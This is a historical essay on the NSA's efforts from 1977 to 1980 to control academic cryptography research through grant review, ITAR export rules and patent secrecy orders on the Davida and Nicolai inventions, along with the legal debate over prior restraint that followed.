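The NSA was unimpressed by public-key cryptography as a product. In its 1981 history, the agency objected that the keys would need to be about 1,000 bits long, that a single garbled bit would ruin a whole message, and that an impostor could supply a false public key and pose as someone else. It also noted that the method's security was uncertain because few mathematicians had ever had much reason to look for a fast way to factor large numbers.

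The agency was worried because talented people had started working on cryptography in public. It thought their papers were more likely to help foreign governments improve their ciphers than to endanger American ones. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, explains that a single published breakthrough might force the government to replace machines decades early, because some American encoding equipment dated from shortly after the Second World War and the agency was designing codes to last through 2030.

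Inman later told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreign users adopted the new methods much more slowly than he had expected. The damage to the NSA's intelligence gathering was less dramatic than he had feared. His fear may still have been reasonable in 1977, when the agency was losing its near-monopoly and could not predict how quickly its targets would react.

### The attempt to control research funding

Almost all the money for serious unclassified research in cryptography came from the government, much of it from the National Science Foundation (NSF). Hellman had an NSF grant. In 1975 one of the foundation's grantees asked whether the law allowed only the NSA to fund cryptography research. NSF's lawyers found no basis for this.

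Two NSA officials, David Boak and Cecil Corry, visited NSF in the spring of 1977 to discuss the matter. Johnson dates the visit to April and Wallerstein to May. The two agencies had been in occasional contact since the early 1970s, and NSF had let the NSA comment on the technical merits of some proposals. John Pasta, who directed the foundation's division of mathematical and computer research, thought that academic freedom was at stake and would not give the NSA any control over grants. NSF agreed to send cryptography proposals to the NSA for review, but it warned that it would not accept an unexplained recommendation against funding, and it kept the final decision for itself.

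Reviewing proposals was a poor way to spot dangerous research. The NSA had reviewed and approved the application for the NSF grant that Rivest later used to develop RSA. Corrigan-Gibbs quotes a complaint in another internal history that Rivest's proposal was "so general that the Agency did not spot the threat." Other proposals posed the same difficulty, because researchers apply for money before they know what they will find.

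The Office of Naval Research, which like the NSA belonged to the Defense Department, had also helped to fund RSA. After Inman became NSA director, he visited the office's head and obtained a commitment to coordinate future cryptography grants with the NSA, the kind of promise that Pasta had refused to make. The NSA admitted in 1981 that it had not yet pushed hard on funding, and it blamed the grant officials, most of whom came from universities and sympathized with researchers. The NSA's arrangement with NSF lasted without a serious clash until 1980, when the NSA objected to a proposal from Adleman.

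### Joseph Meyer's letter

NSA officials were also considering whether they could use ITAR, the export rules on weapons and related technical data, to stop publication. Cryptographic devices were on ITAR's Munitions List, so exporting them required a license. According to Johnson, an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer promoted the idea inside the agency, where it was one of several under discussion.

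In July 1977 Meyer wrote to E. K. Gannett, a staff official at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the professional society that had published *New Directions in Cryptography* and was about to hold a conference where Hellman's group would present new work. Meyer, an IEEE member, used plain paper, gave his home address and did not mention his employer. He wrote that IEEE groups had been "publishing and exporting technical articles on encryption and cryptology," a field that ITAR covered. He listed the journal issues that contained Hellman's articles, without naming Hellman, and argued that many such papers needed government approval before publication. He added that the IEEE and its authors might also be breaking the laws on atomic secrets and classified information.

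Meyer's argument depended on treating publication as a form of export. If a description of a cipher was technical data, a journal that mailed the description to a subscriber abroad was exporting it, and so was a speaker who explained it to an audience that included foreigners. An American professor would therefore need a license to give such a lecture in New York State.

The argument had some merit, but it also had two obvious weaknesses. The rules exempted information already published and publicly available, though an author about to publish something new could not rely on that exemption. And a license requirement for scientific papers looked like a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before publication, which American courts presume to be unconstitutional. The Justice Department took that view of ITAR in 1978.

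Gannett sent the letter to members of the society's Information Theory Group without comment, and copies reached the press. Deborah Shapley and Gina Kolata of the magazine *Science* discovered that Meyer worked for the NSA. Shapley accused the agency of harassing scientists and of using a private letter to deliver an official threat that it could later deny.

The Senate committee concluded that Meyer had acted alone and that no NSA official had prompted him. Johnson supports this, and he had less reason than a press officer to protect the agency's reputation because he was writing a classified history for readers inside it. But he also makes clear that Meyer had been arguing for the same policy at work. The NSA was considering what the letter threatened, so scientists who took it as a sign of the agency's intentions were partly right, although they were wrong to think the agency had sent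 it.

### Stanford's advice and the Cornell symposium

Hellman was already in what he later called "a major fight with NSA" over DES, as SciLogs' *The Professor vs. the NSA* recounts from a talk he gave. When he saw Meyer's letter, he asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, whether he and his students could safely go on publishing. In his memo to Schwartz, Hellman accepted that secrecy in cryptography had helped the Allies win the Second World War, but argued that businesses now needed encryption too and that weak commercial cryptography itself threatened national security. He added that he had tried to avoid the NSA's sensitive areas, but that its staff would not tell him what they were.

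Schwartz replied three days before the conference. He found that neither the executive order on classified information nor the Atomic Energy Act prevented anyone from publishing unclassified cryptography research. The remaining danger was the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, the law behind ITAR. Read broadly, it could treat a public talk as an export, but a prosecution might not survive a First Amendment challenge. Schwartz concluded that the group could lawfully publish, and noted that Meyer, at least, disagreed. Hellman remembers Schwartz also telling him that Stanford would defend him in court but could not pay his fine or go to jail for him.

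Graduate students normally present their own work at conferences, and Merkle and another student, Steve Pohlig, were due to speak. Schwartz advised against it. The students were not Stanford employees, so the university might have trouble justifying their legal costs, and a long court case would harm someone starting a career more than a tenured professor. Merkle and Pohlig at first wanted to speak anyway, but after talking to their families, they agreed to let Hellman present their work.

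IEEE went ahead with the symposium at Cornell University in Ithaca, New York. On 10 October 1977 Hellman presented his students' papers while Merkle and Pohlig stood beside him on stage. The government took no action against anyone.

The new methods were already spreading by then. *Scientific American* had described RSA in August, and the inventors had offered a technical report to anyone who sent MIT a stamped envelope. About 7,000 people asked for it. A license requirement could do little to contain a technique that a popular magazine had already explained. Still, even without legal action, Meyer's letter led researchers to consult their lawyers and kept two students from giving their own talks.

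### What the Senate committee found

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence began investigating in late 1977, after the press reports about Meyer. Its staff interviewed people from the NSA, NSF, NBS, IBM and IEEE, as well as outside scientists. In April 1978 the committee released an unclassified summary of a classified study.

The committee cleared the NSA of nearly every charge. It found that the agency had not pressed NSF to withhold grants, and that the government had not harassed scientists directly or indirectly. It also found no truth in a story that NSA pressure had led a university to remove published material from its library shelves. It concluded that the NSA had not tampered with the design of DES, and most of the scientists it consulted thought the standard would be secure enough for at least five to ten years.

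Some of these conclusions depend on how one defines pressure. The committee itself reported that NSA officials had told NSF of their concern about certain grants and had suggested that the NSA help review them. Johnson's account of Pasta's refusal suggests that the NSA wanted more influence than it got. It may matter little to a grant applicant whether the NSA's interest counts as pressure or concern. Inman nevertheless cited the committee's finding on Meyer when he denied that the NSA had tried to suppress academic work.

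The committee did criticize the law, finding that federal rules on cryptology were so vague that they created an uncertainty "not conducive to creative scholarly work." It asked Congress to decide the government's role in public cryptography, and NSF to determine what authority it had to consider national security when awarding grants. It also recommended that NSF and the NSA discuss including the NSA in NSF's peer review, which would have given the NSA a more formal version of the role Pasta had resisted.

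A footnote in the summary gave examples of rules that might affect cryptology, including ITAR, parts of the atomic energy law and the statutes on disclosing official codes. It did not mention the Invention Secrecy Act.

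## The secrecy orders against Davida and Nicolai, 1978

In the spring of 1978 the patent office put secrecy orders on two encryption devices at the NSA's request. These were official orders, whereas Hellman's group at Stanford had faced only a letter about export rules from a man acting on his own. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received the first order on 21 April. Carl Nicolai and his partners, who wanted to sell a cheap voice scrambler, received theirs at about the same time. The recipients protested in public, and the NSA gave up both orders before the end of the year.

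### Davida's key-stream generator

Davida was an associate professor who specialized in computer security, and an NSF grant supported his work. Following the university's normal practice, he signed over the patent rights in his device to the Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation (WARF), which manages patents for the university. WARF applied for a patent in October 1977 and eventually received U.S. Patent 4,202,051.

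The device generates a key stream, a long string of bits that looks random but comes from a short secret key. The sender adds the key stream to the message one bit at a time. If the two bits are the same, the result is 0, and if they differ, it is 1. The receiver uses the same key to generate the same stream and adds it to the encrypted message, which restores the original.

Engineers often make such streams with a shift register, a row of cells that each hold one bit. At every step, the front bit leaves the row and joins the key stream, the others move up one place, and a new bit enters at the back. For example, a register might have four cells that hold 1, 0, 0 and 0 from front to back, and make each new bit by adding the bit that is leaving to the one behind it. The first eight bits of its key stream are 10001001. In a standard computer code, the letter A is 01000001. Adding this to the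 key stream gives 11001000, which the sender transmits.

A register that only adds bits is easy to break. An eavesdropper who guesses that the message begins with A can add A to the transmission and recover the first eight bits of the key stream. Each later bit is a sum of earlier ones, so the eight bits give him four simple equations, enough to work out which cells the register adds. He can then compute the rest of the stream and read the whole message. A longer register doesn't help much, since one with 100 cells can be broken with about 200 known bits.

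Davida's design combined a shift register with a non-linear feedback circuit. A non-linear circuit does more than add bits; it may, for example, multiply some of them together, which makes the equations an eavesdropper has to solve much harder.

Some of this work was already circulating when the order came. Davida had described it in a technical report, which his department's secretary may have sent to anyone who asked. He had also included some of the material in a proposal to NSF.

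### What the order required of him

The patent office sent the order to Davida, to one of his graduate students and to WARF. Davida first heard about it by telephone, and several students waiting to see him overheard the call. He later told the House Committee on Government Operations that a university is not a place where people can keep secrets.

According to Frank Cassell, the university's assistant chancellor for public relations, the order stated that disclosure "might be detrimental to the national security," a lower standard than the Act sets for private inventions. The patent office may simply have used a standard form. Davida could discuss his device only with agents of the US government. Everyone else who knew about it also had to keep quiet, under threat of a fine and prison. The order did not give a reason or an end date, or explain how to appeal. Like other orders of the time,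 it presumably did not name the agency behind it.

Davida also had to report the names of people he had sent the technical report to. He did not know who had asked for copies or who had read his proposal to NSF. The NSA may have read the proposal, since it was already reviewing cryptography proposals for NSF. Davida did not want to draw colleagues into the order by naming them. He also worried that if the material got out, he would have to prove that he had not leaked it.

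### The phasorphone

Nicolai, William Raike and David Miller applied for a patent on their scrambler, which they called the phasorphone, on 20 October 1977. Time magazine reported that it scrambled the voices at both ends of a telephone call or a conversation on citizens' band radio, the short-range radio open to the public. It cost about $100, far less than similar devices on the market.

The accounts differ on how many people were involved. Wallerstein mentions three engineers in Seattle. According to Time, Raike was a mathematician at the navy's postgraduate school in Monterey, California, and had three associates in Seattle. The House committee named three inventors in one part of its report and referred to four in another. The fourth person may have been a business partner who had no share in the invention.

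The scrambler used spread spectrum, a group of techniques that spread a signal over a wider band of frequencies than it needs. The transmitter follows a pattern that looks random. A receiver with the same pattern can reassemble the signal, while other listeners hear something like noise. In one common form, the transmitter measures the signal at short intervals and multiplies each measurement by 1 or −1. If four measurements are 3, 5, 2 and −4, and the pattern is −1, 1, −1, −1, the transmitter sends −3, 5, −2 and 4. The receiver multiplies these by the same pattern to recover the original measurements.

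The security of such a device depends on the pattern. If the pattern comes from a simple shift register, a skilled eavesdropper can predict it, just as they could predict a simple key stream. A cheap scrambler could therefore stop a neighbor from listening in without being much of an obstacle to the NSA.

Other companies already sold speech scramblers, and the partners would have needed an ITAR license to export theirs even without a secrecy order. American exports of cryptographic devices, almost all of them for speech privacy, were worth only $800,000 in fiscal year 1978, according to Commerce Department figures that the House committee obtained. The secrecy order also kept the design from people in the United States and from foreign engineers who might have copied it from the patent.

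### How the NSA decided

*NSA Comes Out of the Closet*, a classified history published in an NSA journal in 1996, describes the agency's debate about the scrambler. The NSA released the history in 2021, more than eleven years after someone requested it, and withheld the author's name.

The agency's staff disagreed about Nicolai's application when they reviewed it in April 1978. Neither the research and engineering directorate nor the communications security directorate, which protected the government's own messages, thought the invention should be classified. Howard Rosenblum, the head of communications security, wrote that Nicolai had made "a sophisticated use of well-known, open-source techniques." He thought so many unclassified spread-spectrum systems were already public that it was "too late to try to close the door" on an invention merely because it used the technique.

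The operations directorate, which gathered foreign intelligence, wanted an order because it considered the invention potentially dangerous. Its concern is understandable even if the scrambler was weak, because an agency that listens to many calls has to spend some effort on each scrambled one, and a $100 device might have let many more people scramble their calls.

Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, sided with operations. He told *Science* in October 1978 that he had personally authorized the order, and that in cases of uncertainty the agency should "err on the side of national security." The wartime patent board had followed much the same rule. But the rule dealt with uncertainty about the danger, so it did not answer Rosenblum's objection that an order could no longer keep the technique secret.

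The NSA was also short of time. The partners no longer needed a foreign-filing license once Nicolai's application turned six months old, on 20 April 1978. Davida's application, also filed in October 1977, reached the six-month limit that same month. Both orders came at about the time the NSA would have lost its simplest way to keep the inventions in the country. Inman later complained to the House committee that the Act forces officials to make "a quick, snap decision."

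Nobody at Inman's level had examined Davida's application. Inman said middle managers decided such cases at the time, and the agency had no internal way to challenge their decisions. After he learned of the order from press coverage, he arranged for a committee of more senior staff to review any request for secrecy. He said Nicolai's application had gone through the new review.

The dates do not fit Inman's account, which makes the agency look as if it had learned from a mistake before its second disputed decision. The House committee places both orders at about 21 April, before any newspaper had reported on Davida's. According to the NSA's history, Inman's new criteria were also already in use that month. Perhaps he had set the criteria earlier and a manager asked for the Davida order without applying them, or perhaps senior staff reviewed the Nicolai order after it had gone out.

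### The university's response

The chancellor in Milwaukee, Werner Baum, wrote to the director of NSF and asked for help. Before the director answered, the *Milwaukee Sentinel* published the story and the *New York Times* picked it up. Within days newspapers across the United States carried it, and journalists in Canada and Britain took an interest. On 15 June, eight weeks after the order, Davida received a one-paragraph document from the patent office headed "Rescinding Order."

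Cassell described the case to a Senate small business subcommittee during hearings on government patent policy. Higher Education Daily's *Universities, Researches Make Little from Patented Inventions* (1978) reported his testimony a week after the order ended. Cassell thought the case had left serious questions open even though the university had won. He asked whether officials should be able to stop a citizen from speaking or publishing without a court's involvement, and whether they should have to show that a threat to national security was real. He also feared that such orders could frighten professors away from subjects an intelligence agency disliked.

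WARF could have petitioned the patent office to lift the order. Its patent counsel, Howard Bremer, wrote in *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock* (1978) that it had not. The letter went to an association of university business officers that had asked for copies of the documents. Bremer believed that the university administration had got the order lifted by other means.

Inman had telephoned Baum to object to the university's campaign. He called the complaint about academic freedom a "bum rap" because he thought Davida had chosen to seek a patent and share his work only for profit. If Davida had published in an academic journal, Inman said, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order."

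Inman was right about the law, but his view of Davida's motives had less support. Davida replied in 1980 that most of the profit from a patent would go to the university, which used such money for research and so could rely less on government funding. He had also put his work in a report for other researchers before the order came, and the order stopped him from publishing as well as profiting.

### The inventors' response

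Nicolai's partners had a product to sell, and they went to the press. Time reported that NSA officials had been impressed enough to offer them research contracts and, when they declined, consulting work, which they also refused. Time also wrote that the patent office then rejected their application, though a secrecy order only delays the grant of a patent.

Nicolai accused the NSA of planning to "limit the privacy of the American people." He said it had been bugging telephones for years and was now trying to suppress a device that made this harder. The public had reason to take the charge seriously, because congressional investigators had recently revealed that the NSA and its predecessors had obtained copies of most telegrams entering and leaving the United States from 1945 to 1975. But that program concerned international telegrams, and nothing in the internal debate suggests that anyone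 at the NSA wanted to listen to Americans on citizens' band radio. Inman said in January 1979 that when the agency asked for secrecy orders, it considered only how the spread of advanced cryptography abroad would harm its mission.

Inman told the House committee that on the day the partners' lawyer contacted him about the order, their public relations representative also called for as much publicity as possible. Inman said the NSA had helped to market the device, because buyers would assume that anything the agency wanted to restrict must be good.

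The patent office lifted the order on 11 October 1978. An inventor who applies abroad within a year of the first application can generally keep the original filing date there. For the scrambler, that year ended on 20 October, so the partners had nine days left to apply. They obtained a Canadian patent, and the patent office issued their American patent, number 4,188,580, in February 1980.

### Why the agency gave way

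The NSA officially said it dropped the Davida order because the material had already appeared in the open literature. Inman told the House committee that the order had been "a very well meaning attempt to hold the line" after others had already crossed it. This explanation is plausible, since Davida had been circulating his own report. But the report was as public in April, when the order was issued, as in June, when it ended, so prior publication doesn't explain why the NSA changed its mind. The reversal required someone senior to look at the case again, and by Inman's own account press coverage prompted that review.

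The university's standing probably helped too. Baum could write directly to the head of a federal agency and speak to Inman himself. Nicolai's partners had a lawyer and a publicist, and their order lasted 173 days, compared with 55 for Davida's. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the NSA could blame the Davida order on a middle manager, while withdrawing the Nicolai order meant reversing the director's own decision.

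Publicity seems the best explanation for the NSA's second reversal. The weakness of the technical case does not explain the timing, because two directorates had told Inman in April that the scrambler did not deserve an order, and none of the published accounts mentions a new technical finding between then and October. In those months, however, the order had publicized the device and embarrassed the agency. The weak technical case did matter once the NSA reconsidered, because it gave the agency little reason to defend the order.

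In 1980 the House committee raised a possible legal error in the Davida case. Davida's patent acknowledges that the government has rights in the invention under an NSF grant. If those rights amounted to a property interest, which was unsettled, the patent office should not have shown the application to the NSA. Davida's device would then not count as a private invention, and Nicolai's case is the better example of the power to impose secrecy orders on people who have taken no government money. Inman did not mention this problem when he explained the reversal, so it probably played no part in the decision.

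The patent office was unlikely to catch such an error. In 1980 Representative Ted Weiss of New York asked a patent official what the office would do if the NSF had paid for an invention and required its publication, but the NSA wanted it kept secret. The official replied that the office would impose a secrecy order, although it would raise any obvious doubts first. The House committee concluded that the office gave the NSA "too much the benefit of the doubt." It also refused to excuse the Davida order as a middle manager's mistake, because the Act makes the head of the agency responsible.

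By March 1980, Inman required a board of the NSA's most senior and experienced employees to agree before the agency asked for a secrecy order. The agency had also been dropping old orders, 62 of them in a single recent year, and only seven remained. Six covered cryptologic inventions from the 1930s and the seventh dated from 1967, so none applied to the new academic work.

At least one NSA official thought the agency had been too quick to ask for secrecy. *History COMSEC II*, the agency's 1981 internal history, warned that people who favored classification were capable of "asserting irreparable harm where little or none exists," and gave as an example "past insistence on patent secrecy for trivial devices." It did not name the devices, but the remark would fit the phasorphone.

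### Why the public-key patents drew no order

Stanford and MIT applied for patents on public-key cryptography in the same months as Davida and Nicolai. Stanford's application covered Diffie, Hellman and Merkle's method of agreeing on a key, and MIT's covered RSA. Both universities got their patents, Stanford in 1980 and MIT in 1983, and neither received a secrecy order.

| Invention | US application | What was already public | Government funding | Secrecy order |
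|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's key agreement | September 1977 | The method, since November 1976 | NSF | None |
| Davida's key-stream generator | October 1977 | A technical report and, according to Inman, other literature | NSF | April to June 1978 |
| Nicolai's voice scrambler | October 1977 | The general techniques | None reported | April to October 1978 |
| MIT's RSA | December 1977 | The method, by August 1977 | NSF and the navy | None |

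If the NSA had chosen its targets by importance, it would have started with the public-key inventions. Its officials considered the Stanford technique classified, while its specialists saw the scrambler as a clever use of familiar methods.

Stanford and MIT most likely avoided secrecy orders because their inventions were already famous. American law gave inventors a year after publication to apply for a patent, so the universities could seek patents on methods that were already published. An order on RSA would have forbidden its inventors to discuss something that thousands of people had written to MIT to ask about. Inman acknowledged in January 1979 that the Act works only if the invention is not already public.

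Davida received an order even though his material was also partly public, perhaps because the reviewers didn't know that it was. The NSA had known since 1976 that public-key cryptography was no longer secret, but a middle manager could more easily have missed a technical report from a department in Milwaukee.

Fear of bad publicity might have protected MIT's application, which became six months old in June 1978, just as the Davida order ended. Stanford's application reached six months in March, before the press had heard of Davida, so such fear cannot have protected it.

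The law did not favor the public-key inventors either. If the navy's funding gave it a property interest in RSA, a secrecy order on RSA would have had to meet an easier test than the order on Nicolai's scrambler did. MIT's inventors were safer than Nicolai because they had published before they applied for a patent.

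## The dispute over whether the government could restrict private research, 1978–1980

Because the NSA gave up both secrecy orders in 1978, no court decided whether the government could stop Davida or Nicolai from describing their inventions. Justice Department lawyers, who were already studying a similar question about ITAR, concluded in May 1978 that the rules as they stood could not constitutionally require researchers to get a license before disclosing cryptographic ideas. Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, disagreed and argued that his agency had too little power over private research.

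### Prior restraint

American courts presume that a ban on speech before publication, called a prior restraint, is unconstitutional, even in some cases where the government could punish the same speech afterward. If prosecutors charge a professor over a paper she has published, they have to persuade a jury that it broke the law, and other people can read it in the meantime. If she instead needs a license to publish, an official can keep everyone from reading the paper by refusing or delaying the license. Publishing without one is a crime even if the paper is harmless.

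In the leading case, from June 1971, the government tried to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions on Vietnam. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers by six votes to three, because the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying a prior restraint. The justices wrote separate opinions and did not agree on a single test. Lawyers often cite Justice Potter Stewart's opinion, which would allow a ban only if disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

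The NSA supplied one of the government's examples of such damage. The House Committee on Government Operations recounted it in 1980, drawing on an article by the press critic Ben Bagdikian. Noel Gayler, the NSA's director at the time, sent an appeals judge, David Bazelon, the decoded text of a North Vietnamese naval order from August 1964, sealed inside three envelopes. Government lawyers argued that publishing it would reveal that the United States could read enemy messages in combat, and would lead to American deaths. George Wilson, a *Post* reporter, then found the same text in a volume of Senate hearings that the government had printed. Bazelon would not have learned of the mistake if he had taken the agency's word, though one bad example doesn't prove that the NSA's warnings were usually wrong.

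A licensing system for speech can be constitutional if it brings disputes before a judge quickly. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required cinemas to submit films to a state board of censors. The Court held that a state could review films in advance only if the censor had to go to court to justify a ban, carried the burden of proof and got a prompt decision. Neither ITAR nor the Invention Secrecy Act had such a procedure. Under the Act, the patent office could silence an inventor without asking a judge.

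### The Justice Department's opinion of May 1978

Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, asked the Justice Department whether ITAR's restrictions on cryptographic information violated the First Amendment when applied to scientists and mathematicians who worked without government supervision or support. The department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, answered in *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography*, dated 11 May 1978, less than three weeks after the order on Davida. John Harmon, the assistant attorney general in charge of the office, signed the opinion.

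The Justice Department's *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1981) summarizes Harmon's objection to the breadth of the rules. ITAR appeared to require a State Department license before anyone under American jurisdiction communicated technical data to a foreigner. That covered a company selling arms abroad, but it could also cover almost anyone in a discussion from which the data might reach a foreign national. The State Department therefore controlled a good deal of constitutionally protected speech, and because it did so by granting or refusing licenses in advance, the system was a prior restraint.

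Harmon found few precedents. He thought the closest comparison was the automatic secrecy of atomic information, but apparently nobody had challenged those controls on First Amendment grounds. He also found no First Amendment rulings on patent law's secrecy provisions. He concluded that ITAR's existing provisions were "unconstitutional insofar as they establish a prior restraint on disclosure of cryptographic ideas" that private scientists had developed.

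Harmon still thought that a requirement to submit cryptographic information before publication might be constitutional if it met two conditions. The standards had to be precise enough to prevent arbitrary decisions, and the government had to seek a prompt court ruling whenever it wanted to block a disclosure. A rule that named particular kinds of cipher and gave officials two weeks to persuade a judge might have passed, but a ban on publishing whatever the NSA considered harmful would have failed.

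In a footnote, Harmon considered whether the government would have to pay for ideas it suppressed, since the Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property. He was unsure, partly because he doubted that anyone could patent a cryptographic algorithm. Stanford and MIT later got patents on their public-key methods.

The opinion had less authority than a court ruling, and Inman rejected it. He told Congress in March 1980 that the general counsels of the NSA and the Defense Department disagreed with it and that it did not bind his agency. But Justice Department prosecutors would have had to bring any criminal case under ITAR, so the NSA could not easily ignore their department's view of the law.

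Neither Press nor the Justice Department published the opinion, which Press treated as confidential advice. A House subcommittee made it public on 28 February 1980, more than 21 months after Harmon signed it. Until then, researchers knew of Joseph Meyer's warning that they might need a license to publish, but not that the government's lawyers considered such a requirement unconstitutional.

### Which disclosures could require a license

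Inman preferred a court decision from the summer of 1978, *United States v. Edler Industries*. Edler, an American aerospace firm, had agreed to help a French company with a technique for making rocket and missile parts. The State Department refused to license the arrangement, Edler sent the information anyway, and a trial court convicted the firm. The appeals court upheld the government's power to require a license but ordered a new trial under a narrower reading of ITAR. On that reading, the rules covered only technical data "significantly and directly related" to specific items on the Munitions List. If the data also had peaceful uses, the rules applied only if the exporter knew, or had reason to know, that the recipient intended a military use.

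Inman took the decision as support for his view that ITAR was constitutional. It did support him where a company had a contract to help a foreign arms maker. But the court had upheld the rules by narrowing them, and the Justice Department reaffirmed Harmon's opinion that August because the case had not settled whether the rules could restrict cryptographic ideas.

In a February 1980 newsletter, the State Department tried to reassure researchers that ITAR did not cover general mathematics or basic theoretical research, and that nobody needed approval to publish technical data in the United States. But it still claimed control over algorithms "purporting to have advanced cryptologic application," and over academic talks and informal discussions that disclosed them to foreigners. On this reading, a professor could publish an algorithm in an American journal but might need a license to explain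 it to a foreign student before publication. The House committee thought the newsletter clarified little.

Theodore Olson, who headed the Office of Legal Counsel under President Reagan, went further into these distinctions in the 1981 opinion. The State Department had proposed a revision of ITAR and wanted to know whether it was constitutional. Olson sorted the disclosures it covered by the speaker's connection to the foreign user:

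- An American firm that contracts to help a foreign company develop military technology can be subject to a licensing requirement, as in *Edler*, because its advice is part of the deal.
- A firm that discloses technical data to promote a sale can probably be subject to one too, since courts give advertising less protection than other speech.
- A speaker with no connection to a foreign enterprise generally cannot, even if she has reason to believe that someone might take the information abroad and use it to make arms.

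Olson's examples of unconnected speakers were a university lecturer and an engineer talking to foreign friends at home. He wrote that charging a fee does not turn information into commercial speech, because otherwise every author who sold a book would lose protection. He allowed for exceptions, such as giving an adversary military information for immediate use against the United States. He also thought the answer might differ if the data had only military applications. That would not describe most academic cryptography, which banks could use as well as armies.

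Unlike Harmon's suggested remedy, the proposed revision did not require the government to seek court approval. The Justice Department considered the revision an improvement but advised the State Department to narrow it further. No court ruled on how export controls applied to a researcher's own cryptographic work until the software cases of the 1990s.

### Inman's case for new powers

In October 1978 Inman gave the magazine *Science* the first press interview by any NSA director. He said he wanted a discussion of what could be done between "the two extremes of 'that's classified' and 'that's academic freedom'." *Science* reported that the NSA would like authority similar to what the Atomic Energy Act gave the government over private atomic research. In January 1979 Inman made his case more fully in a speech to a military communications association. The House committee later quoted the speech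 at length.

He began by repeating the NSA's worries that open research would lead foreign governments to improve their ciphers and would expose the principles behind American ones. He said the agency would not still be intercepting foreign communications if it did not at least occasionally break a code, and that talented scholars working on the same problems would probably repeat some of those successes. He could not give details without revealing secrets, but he insisted that he had "not lightly accepted" that unrestricted private work was a threat.

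Existing law gave the government little power to restrict private research. The Invention Secrecy Act did not apply to people who never sought a patent, and Inman knew of no limit on publishing private research within the United States or on exporting the publications. He wanted stronger controls on exports of equipment and closely related technical data, but he wanted scholars in different countries to remain free to exchange basic research.

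Inman did not want to stop private cryptography, which he thought could benefit both the government and business. He also said that officials should be very cautious about restricting publication at home. If Congress did allow such restrictions, he wanted safeguards that in several respects were stronger than those of the Invention Secrecy Act:

| | Invention Secrecy Act | Inman's proposed criteria, 1979 |
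|---|---|---|
| What the government could restrict | Inventions in patent applications | A "central core" of critical cryptologic information, with or without a patent application |
| Grounds | An agency head's opinion that disclosure would be detrimental | A likely and discernible harm to national security, which the government must prove |
| Role of the courts | None before the order | The government must obtain a court's approval, perhaps from a special court that can protect secrets |
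| Compensation | Available once the patent office finds the invention patentable | Full, fair and prompt payment for lost economic benefit |

These criteria are close to the conditions in Harmon's opinion. They also answer two questions that Frank Cassell of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee raised after the Davida order: whether courts should be involved and whether officials should have to demonstrate a real threat. Researchers would have had more protection than Davida did, but the government could have restricted far more of their work.

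Inman recalled that the disputes of his first months in office had convinced him that the government needed a new law. By the time he testified in March 1980, however, he was looking for some form of regulation, "not necessarily" a statute, and thought it would work only if researchers agreed to it.

Inman also testified that none of the ideas published so far was new to the government, which had usually examined them years earlier, either directly or through collaborators. NSA staff were more worried about what the same people might discover in the next ten years, so his case for restricting publication depended mainly on a prediction. The House committee replied that outsiders had almost no way to test whether the government already knew the published ideas. Inman's claim was at least partly right in the most important case, since GCHQ had developed public-key cryptography first and shared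 it with the NSA.

### The test of the Atomic Energy Act

Two months after Inman's speech, the government used the Atomic Energy Act to stop a magazine from publishing technical information. *The Progressive*, of Madison, Wisconsin, planned to print an article called "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It—Why We're Telling It." On 26 March 1979 Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction against it, describing a choice between the right to continued life and freedom of the press. While the magazine's appeal was pending, essentially the same information appeared elsewhere. The government dropped the case before the appeals court decided whether Warren had been right, and the magazine published its article. Under a final settlement in September 1980, the government released about 95 percent of the secret court papers, and the defendants had to pay their own legal costs of about $250,000.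 The case offers limited support for restricting cryptography, because it concerned hydrogen bombs, and a statute specifically covered atomic secrets.

### The researchers' replies

Davida and the historian David Kahn appeared alongside Inman at the March 1980 hearing. Davida argued that no one could separate basic research in computer science from its applications. He said that many areas of mathematics were relevant to cryptography, and that an engineer with a microprocessor could turn an abstract procedure into an encryption machine almost overnight. A limit on applications would therefore restrict theoretical work too. Kahn thought that policing ideas was impossible and that trying to would harm the country more than it helped. Inman conceded that it would be "extraordinarily difficult."

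Davida's point also gave the NSA some reason to worry, since a published idea that is easy to turn into a machine is easy for a foreign government to use. In a report to Congress in early 1980, the Commerce Department had concluded that publications about technology in general rarely did serious damage to national security, because a foreign factory usually needs detailed practical knowledge that companies don't publish. That reasoning is weaker for a cipher, which a competent programmer might build from a good paper.

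The department's other objections also applied to cryptography. It estimated that Americans had published 1.5 million scientific and technical reports in 1978 and thought monitoring them would be extremely expensive. It also warned that scientists who feared censorship might avoid sensitive subjects. But less than a month after submitting the report, the department made the organizers of a California conference on computer memory withdraw their invitations to Soviet and East European scientists.

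Martin Hellman questioned whether the NSA had much intelligence left to lose. In a draft paper of March 1980, he wrote that only developing countries still lacked secure cipher equipment, and that they too were improving theirs. He cited Kahn's estimate that the agency could break only 4 percent of the messages it intercepted. This was an outsider's guess, and even a small share of messages might include very valuable ones. Hellman argued more convincingly that the United States had the most to lose from weak encryption because it relied on computers more than any other country. Wallerstein later raised a similar concern, that foreign agents might cause economic chaos by altering data in American computers. Better encryption was one defense, so too much secrecy about research could damage national security.

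Cipher Deavours, a mathematician who had helped found the journal *Cryptologia*, told the subcommittee that the NSA had already kept articles out of print without using any legal power. In a March 1980 letter, he described three cases from the journal's first three years. Robert Morris of Bell Laboratories withdrew an accepted article on an obsolete cipher machine, evidently after a visit from NSA staff. Scientists at Sandia Laboratories withdrew an offer to submit work on prime numbers after someone pressured their superiors. The third case was Deavours's own 100-page paper on how Polish codebreakers had solved the German Enigma machine before the Second World War. He voluntarily sent it to the NSA and asked for a reply in about two weeks. About three months later, an official asked him not to publish because "it would hurt us." Deavours told the subcommittee's staff that he was willing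 to hold the paper back but "wanted a decent reason."

### The House hearings and report

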